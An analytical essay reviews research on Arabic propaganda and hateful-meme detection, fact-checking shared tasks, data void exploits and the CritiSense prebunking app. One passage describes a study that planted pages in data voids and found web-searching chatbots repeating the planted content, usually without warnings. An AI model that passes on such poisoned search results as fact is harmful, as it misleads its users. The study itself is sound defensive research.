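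Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues (2025), in *MemeIntel*, did the same for memes. Their dataset, MemeXplain, adds explanations by GPT-4o to an English collection of hateful memes and to ArMeme, a set of about 6,000 Arabic memes that Alam and four colleagues had published in 2024. Human raters gave the Arabic explanations of ArMeme's memes more than 4.6 on every measure. In a sample of 200 English explanations of the same memes, plausibility averaged only 3.81, so an English-speaking moderator who relied on them would get less plausible explanations.

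The order of training affected the results on ArMeme. A Llama model that learned labels and explanations together had a macro-F1 of 0.257. When it learned the labels first and then both, it scored 0.536, compared with 0.452 for labels alone. The two-stage model also received more training, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. Its accuracy of 72.1% was 1.4 points above the best earlier result, but an older Arabic model that used only the text had a slightly higher macro-F1, at 0.551. On the English memes, accuracy rose by 2.2 points to 79.9%. These figures come from the preprint. The published abstract, listed on *Firoj Alam*, gives gains of about 3% and 7%.

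### Whether an explanation shows the real reason

A fluent explanation does not show why a model chose its label. Both teams asked raters about "faithfulness", which Kmainasi and colleagues define as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the label. But people had chosen the labels, and the model that wrote the explanations was told to justify them. A rater can judge how well an explanation justifies a label but cannot know whether it gives the annotators' reason.

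Another problem with the fine-tuned PropXplain model is that it gives its label before its explanation. Because a language model generates text in order, the explanation cannot have led to the label. Training on explanations may still have changed how the model processes text.

One of the paper's examples shows how easily a model can generate a plausible explanation for either answer. In the example, a speaker recalls asking one person after another for a bond worth half a billion dollars. The original Llama model classified the fragment as propagandistic, and its explanation was that this was a personal anecdote probably meant to persuade. The fine-tuned version's answer matched the annotators' label of not propagandistic, and its explanation described the fragment as a straightforward statement without manipulative language.

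A better test would be to remove the words given as the reason for a label and see whether the label changes. If the explanation for a propaganda label is the word "traitor", but the detector still flags the sentence without it, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The published results include no test of this kind. Readers can still treat the explanations as arguments and check them against the text, and Hasanain and colleagues cite a user study in which explanations encouraged critical thinking. But a persuasive explanation could also make people accept a wrong label that they would otherwise have doubted.

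### From ArMeme to ArGuard

Memes are difficult because their meaning often depends on how the words and picture fit together, and on jokes or public figures that outsiders do not recognise. Accuracy can also be a misleading measure, because about two-thirds of ArMeme is labelled "not propaganda" and a system that always gave that answer would be right on 65.8% of the test set. PaliGemma 2, one of the models Kmainasi and colleagues fine-tuned, performed almost exactly as that system would, with 65.9% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.200.

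The group later worked on a much larger scale. Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues (2026) combined 38 public datasets to build MemeLens, a vision-language model for 20 tasks, including recognising hate, propaganda, humour and emotion. They found that models needed training on both pictures and text, and that fine-tuning on a single dataset could make them too specialised.

One track of the 2026 ArGuard contest tested systems on detecting hateful Arabic memes, and the other dealt with harmful prompts. A meme counted as hateful only if it attacked people for a protected characteristic, such as religion, nationality or disability. Of the 500 test memes, 148 were hateful.

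A system that called all 500 harmless would have an accuracy of 70.4%. To find its macro-F1, we first need its F1 for each class, which combines precision (the share of memes given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of memes deserving the label that receive it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the harmless class, precision is 352 ÷ 500, or 0.704, and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.83. F1 for the hateful class is 0 because the system finds no hateful examples. The macro-F1, which is the average of the two, is about 0.41.

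The organisers' simple baseline had an accuracy of 70.6%, classifying only one more meme correctly than this rule. But its macro-F1 was 0.678 because, unlike the rule, it found some hateful memes, though it also raised some false alarms. The winning system combined 22 models and reached 84.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.823. Systems that used only the text beat many of those that combined a text model with image features, but the top three all used vision-language models fine-tuned on text and images together. According to Alam and colleagues, the remaining errors were mostly confusions between hateful mockery and harmless sarcasm or humour, where the correct label depends on who the target is.

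In the second task, teams had to assign finer labels: seven kinds of attack, such as dehumanization and incitement, plus humour, sarcasm and "other". The best macro-F1 was 0.419, from a system built on MemeLens. The score is low because the task is hard, but it is also an unreliable measurement. The "exclusion" label had only three test memes and 14 training examples, yet it counted for a tenth of the score. A team that went from finding none of the three to finding one, with no false alarms, would have gained 0.05, which is more than the 0.029 gap between first and second place.

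### What the group asks of evaluation

Abouzied and colleagues write that recent accuracy scores for Arabic factuality, propaganda and claim verification range from 0.55 to 0.95. The range covers different tasks and datasets, so a newsroom can't use it to judge how well a particular detector would work. A system that has learned nothing can score 0.70, as the meme contest shows.

The group first compares language models with the best systems built for each task. LAraBench, a 2024 benchmark that Alam co-wrote, tests language models on a range of Arabic tasks. Hasanain and colleagues cite it among several studies that found GPT models close to the best specialised systems, but in their own experiments GPT-4 was far behind on propaganda, which a good average over many tasks would have hidden. LlamaLens, a model that the group fine-tuned for news and social media, beat the previous best results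 on 23 test sets and roughly matched them on eight, according to Tanbih, QCRI's media-analysis project. This supports specialised training, although the comparison was with the systems of early 2025.

Tests also have to cover the language people use, including dialects. AraDiCE, by Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2025), includes about 45,000 examples that software translated into Arabic dialects and people then corrected. It also has separate questions about the culture of the Gulf, Egypt and the Levant. Models built for Arabic did better on dialect tasks than multilingual ones, but still struggled to identify, write and translate dialects. Correcting translations costs less than collecting original posts, but the results may lack the slang and mixed spelling of real social media.

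A public test set can also end up in a model's training data, so that a high score partly reflects memorization. BALSAM, a community benchmark by Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, including Alam (2025), therefore keeps its test answers hidden and scores models on a central platform. It has 37,000 test examples across 78 tasks. The risk of contamination grows as developers train on more of the web, and it applies to ArPro, whose labels are public.

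This work depends on correct labels. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov, Alam and colleagues (2025) had an expert continuously oversee annotators labelling 22 persuasion techniques in memes. They found that agreement between annotators was not enough to show that labels were correct, since annotators can share the same misunderstanding. The expert's feedback also worked better for some kinds of error than for others. They recommend expert oversight and regular audits, and propose a model for deciding when the expert should step in, to keep the cost down.

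### Labels, politics and culture

An expert can correct an annotator's misreading of the guidelines, but cannot settle a political disagreement. Whether a reader considers "resistance" or "regime" a loaded word may depend on which side they support, and a detector trained on one community's labels will reproduce that community's judgement. This problem is hardest to avoid in PropXplain, whose tweets all come from a search on the Israeli-Palestinian war in November 2023.

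The agreement figures partly support the objection. ArPro's first three annotators worked separately, and their agreement on whether a paragraph was propagandistic was only 0.296 out of a possible 1. On the techniques, it was 0.243. Each annotator agreed more with the final labels, averaging 0.622 on the yes-or-no question, but the consolidators had seen the annotators' marks before deciding, so this was not an independent check.

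Low agreement does not necessarily mean political disagreement, however, because annotators with 23 techniques to remember can overlook one or confuse it with another. The companion paper cites a ranking from a multilingual project in which loaded language was among the easier techniques to annotate, which is reassuring because it makes up so much of ArPro. Agreement on whether ArGuard's memes were hateful was 0.91, so trained annotators can apply a narrower definition consistently, though Bassi and colleagues' results suggest that consistent labels are not necessarily neutral.

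Naming techniques is a partial answer, because supporters and opponents of the invented port can agree that "traitor" is name-calling even if they disagree about whether it is deserved. But the labels can mislead when someone uses them to judge the whole text. In one ArPro paragraph, a newspaper reports that Iran's leaders blamed protests on a "conspiracy" involving the United States, Israel and "Iranian traitors abroad". The annotators marked smears, loaded language and name-calling, although the newspaper was attributing those words to the leaders. A system that rated news outlets by counting such paragraphs would give outlets lower ratings for accurately reporting what politicians say.

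Alam and his co-authors accept that the labels are subjective. Hasanain and colleagues write that subjectivity inevitably introduces biases into ArPro, which they tried to limit with Arabic guidelines, examples from Arabic news and several rounds of annotator training. Abouzied and colleagues recommend guidelines that follow the annotators' own norms. Such guidelines should make labels more consistent within a community but less suitable for judging another community's speech. This matters more because the ArPro paper names policymakers among the possible users of such detectors, and a government could treat a disputed label as an objective finding.

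The published results do not compare how people with different politics or nationalities labelled the same text. Researchers could make this comparison by giving the war tweets to annotators with opposing views and publishing both sets of labels. Hasanain and colleagues plan to release the individual annotators' labels as well as the final ones, which would at least let others see where people disagreed.

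## Fact-checking, gaps in search results and user education

Alongside detectors, Alam and his co-authors want software to bring doubtful claims to human fact-checkers, credible organisations to fill gaps in search results, and users to learn to recognise manipulation and correct one another.

### Finding and matching claims

Fact-checkers cannot check everything, so software can help them choose which claims to check. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence. A system first estimates whether a claim deserves a person's time, then looks for earlier fact-checks of it, because people keep rewording and recirculating disproved claims. The remaining steps are gathering evidence, reaching a verdict and writing an article that explains it.

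Alam worked on the matching step with Shaden Shaar and four others. Their 2022 paper, *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers*, is about finding every previously checked claim in a document. Suppose a speech contains 40 claims and fact-checkers checked six of them last year. A tool that finds those six lets fact-checkers focus on the other 34. Someone still has to confirm each match, because "unemployment has doubled since 2010" and "unemployment has doubled since 2020" share nearly every word but may deserve different verdicts.

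In the 2025 article, Abouzied and colleagues similarly propose that software point fact-checkers to claims worth checking, and that the verdicts of Arab fact-checking groups such as Misbar and Fatabyyano be used to train better software.

CheckThat!, a yearly series of shared tasks, tests systems on separate steps of fact-checking. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* (Alam, Struß and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2025 edition, in which 83 teams took part. One task was to turn a rambling social media post into a single checkable claim. Another was to decide whether a sentence from a news article was subjective. For that task, Arabic had 4,697 labelled sentences, more than any other language, yet its best macro-F1 was 0.688. German had only 1,862 sentences and a best score of 0.852, so a shortage of labelled data cannot explain the gap.

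A third task dealt with claims containing numbers or dates. In *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*, Venktesh, Setty and colleagues (2025), including Alam, report that the same team won in every language, with a macro-F1 of 0.962 in Arabic but only 0.503 in Spanish. The general overview swaps these two figures. The Arabic task was easier because it had only true and false claims, while the Spanish one also had "conflicting" claims, which are partly right. Venktesh and colleagues add that the winners may have had too little Spanish training data.

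Alam also seems to have been involved in the 2026 version of this task. The official page, CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2*, doesn't include him among its four organisers, but a competing team's paper, *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), cites an overview of the task with him as fifth author. This time GPT-4o-mini wrote up to 20 lines of reasoning about each claim, and the teams' systems had to rank these and reach a verdict. Of the DS@GT ARC team's two methods, the one that did better on conflicting claims had an F1 of only 0.18 on them in English, compared with 0.88 on false claims and 0.70 on true ones.

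In these contests, software has to give a verdict, not just help people choose what to check. The results are a good reason to leave the verdict to people, at least for half-true claims. Software also has difficulty explaining a verdict. Struß and colleagues report that fact-checking articles written by language models are considerably worse than those written by experts, mainly because the models fail to build a coherent argument from the evidence.

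### How a data void exploit works

A fact-check helps only people who find it. A data void is a search query for which little or no credible content exists. Data & Society's *Data Voids*, a report by Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, describes several ways these gaps arise. For example, writers may stop using an outdated term long before people stop searching for it.

In *Data Void Exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024) trace a case from the investigation into Russia and Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Nellie Ohr, whose husband worked at the US Department of Justice, was little known, and a search for her name found almost nothing. In mid-2017, people who wanted to discredit the investigation began posting unverified stories about her on sites such as Reddit and Twitter. Anyone who looked up her name found those stories first. Influential conservative outlets repeated them in 2018,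 which helped them rank higher in searches. Rebuttals from major news organisations eventually rose too, and the two sides competed for about two years before the results settled.

Getting people to search is an important step, because they tend to trust what they think they have found for themselves.

Abouzied and colleagues, including Alam, recommend tracking the search results for the term, publishing accurate pages early, and linking credible sources in several languages to one another so that search engines rank them higher. They call the supporting experimental study "our research", but Miro Mannino, Junior Garcia, Reem Hazim, Azza Abouzied and Paolo Papotti wrote it without Alam.

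The tracker gives each side a score based on where its pages appear in the results:

Score = sum of (1 ÷ rank) over all of that side's pages

If the disinformer has the pages ranked first and fourth, its score is 1 + 0.25, or 1.25. A mitigator with the second, third and fifth pages scores 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.2, or about 1.03, which is lower despite the extra page. In the Ohr case, ChatGPT-3.5 sorted the pages by side and the researchers checked the results.

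### What the simulation tested

To compare responses, Mannino and colleagues built a game in which Wikipedia stood in for the web. They chose pairs of opposed topics, such as rationalism and empiricism, and arbitrarily called one side the disinformer and the other the mitigator. They assigned each side the pages that linked to its topic but not to the other, which gave rationalism 58 pages and empiricism 117. They removed all of these pages to create a void, then had each side put back one page per turn. A simple search engine ranked the pages by how well they matched the keywords and by PageRank, which scores a page based on the links it receives from other pages.

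The mitigator did best when it published its best-linked pages first. In the first half of the game, this strategy beat the alternatives 95% of the time. It also cost the most at the start, because the researchers assumed that influential pages cost more to obtain. Even so, the disinformer finished ahead in three of the four pairs of topics, so a good strategy delayed the disinformer but did not make up for the mitigator's weaker resources.

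The researchers then replayed the Ohr case with the real pages. Again, publishing the best-linked rebuttals first kept the mitigator ahead for longer early on. The rebuttals' actual order did about as well as a random one, probably because their publishers had not coordinated.

The game is good evidence about which page to publish first, but weaker evidence for the rest of the advice. Both sides began on the same turn, so it did not measure how much a late start hurts. The researchers calculated PageRank only once, from the complete set of pages, so the mitigator could not improve its position by adding links between its sources. They also did not test sources in several languages. Those recommendations are inferences, though reasonable ones given how search engines work.

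A simulated web also has no company that removes spam or changes its ranking rules. It has no readers either, so a higher rank in the game is not evidence that anyone would change their mind.

Chatbots that search the web make the problem harder to track. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), including Abouzied but not Alam, planted one page in each of 56 data voids and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted content appeared in 31% of the test conditions, and only 26.8% of the content that the chatbots cited or used carried a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly. Search rankings do not reveal chatbots' answers, so a tracker would have to sample those as well.

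### Why people do not correct one another

Abouzied and colleagues also want users to challenge false posts, either directly or through schemes such as Community Notes. They draw on studies of Arab and UK participants that group people's reasons for staying silent into four worries: that a correction might damage a relationship, hurt or discredit the other person, achieve nothing, or break a social rule. Participants in both samples overestimated how much corrections damage relationships and how futile they are.

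As a remedy, Abouzied and colleagues propose telling people what others really think, which researchers call the social norms approach. Suppose most members of a family chat group would welcome a polite correction, but each believes that the others would take offence. Nobody corrects anyone, which seems to confirm the belief. A campaign could publish survey results showing that the belief is mistaken. They say similar campaigns have worked for smoking and alcohol. They would also present correction as an act of generosity, which they think suits Arab culture, and add stickers to posts with questions such as "Is this source credible?"

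Telling people that others approve of correction works only if they wrongly expect disapproval. The same article states that social norms may discourage public correction in Arab societies. Where they do, a campaign would have to change the norm itself, which is harder than reporting an existing one. The article cites a study in which question stickers encouraged correction more than ordinary comment boxes did, but it cites no trial of a norms campaign against misinformation.

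### CritiSense and prebunking

Alam's most direct contribution to user education is CritiSense, a free phone app. It uses prebunking, which teaches people to recognise manipulation before they encounter it. In *CritiSense*, Alam, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) treat automatic detection as a backup to users' own judgement. They argue that false stories change quickly, that detectors lack data in many languages, and that warnings on some posts can make unlabelled ones look more credible.

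In a lesson, the user reads a short chapter on a subject such as loaded language, takes a multiple-choice quiz, and immediately sees an explanation of each answer. In a practice section called "The Fake News Factory", the user chooses among manipulation tactics, such as emotional language or invented urgency, in fictional examples and learns why each tactic persuades.

The team wrote the whole exercise in advance instead of having a language model generate it during use, so that the app could not produce new disinformation. This is one of the few cases in Alam's work where the risk of generative AI being misused visibly shaped a design. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons could also help someone write propaganda.

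The lessons, quizzes and practice section are available in Arabic, English, Bangla, French, Hindi, Italian, Filipino, Nepali and Urdu. A separate tool that analyses users' own texts and images works only in Arabic and English. Its model for detecting hateful English memes had a macro-F1 of 0.507, about what random guessing would give, so users would learn little from its results.

In a study of 93 people, 83.9% were satisfied with the app and 90.1% found it easy to use. These figures measure usability, not whether the app made people harder to fool. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 39.8% gave scores low enough to count as detractors, while 31.2% counted as promoters. More than two-thirds of participants were aged 18 to 24, most were educated to bachelor's level, and only about 16 participants preferred to use Arabic alone. The study therefore provides little evidence about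 older Arabic speakers who get their news through family networks.

A smaller test came closer to measuring resistance. Fifty-two people took quizzes before and after using the app, and their accuracy in identifying misleading information rose from 70.2% to 77.4%. The test had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the quizzes. It could also reflect greater suspicion of everything, a side effect Alam and colleagues plan to monitor. They are running a longer study with a control group.

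The evidence for other prebunking tools is stronger for immediate effects than for lasting ones. Alam and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which short videos helped social media users recognise manipulation techniques, and a 2023 meta-analysis that found better judgements of credibility. They also cite a 2020 study in the United States and India in which the benefits of a media literacy lesson persisted after it ended. But they note that most evaluations are one-off online experiments that test people immediately afterwards. The prebunking studies they cite, all from 2023 or earlier, don't establish how long the benefit lasts or whether people share less false material in daily life.

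### Platforms, media and governments

Abouzied and colleagues want platforms to make correction easier. They want news organisations, fact-checkers and civil society groups to build the linked network of credible sources. They expect little help from platforms with managing disinformation, so they want the network to work without that help. They also want public institutions to fund media literacy over the long term, and governments to pay for targeted social media campaigns when misinformation is most dangerous.

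Governments have the money and reach for such campaigns, which could save lives in an epidemic. But the same article lists state-sponsored actors among those who spread disinformation, and it offers no safeguard for when the government running the campaign spreads disinformation itself.

The data void strategy would also work for such a government. Mannino and colleagues write that their game applies to any competing narratives, and that a state may control news channels while a fact-checking team has none. Publishing on well-linked sites first therefore favours whoever already owns them. The researchers found that Italy's state broadcaster, Rai, ranked as high as the *Washington Post* on a measure of online influence, while the Italian fact-checker Pagella Politica ranked far lower.

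The danger is greater when a campaign tells people which claims are false. The article's example, "It's a good thing to correct misinformation online!", does not. A wartime campaign that did would let a government rule on claims about its own conduct. Independent fact-checkers could instead choose the claims and publish their evidence, with public money paying only to distribute the results. The government could still withhold the money if it disliked a verdict. Official backing might also put off people who already mistrust formal media and fact-checkers.
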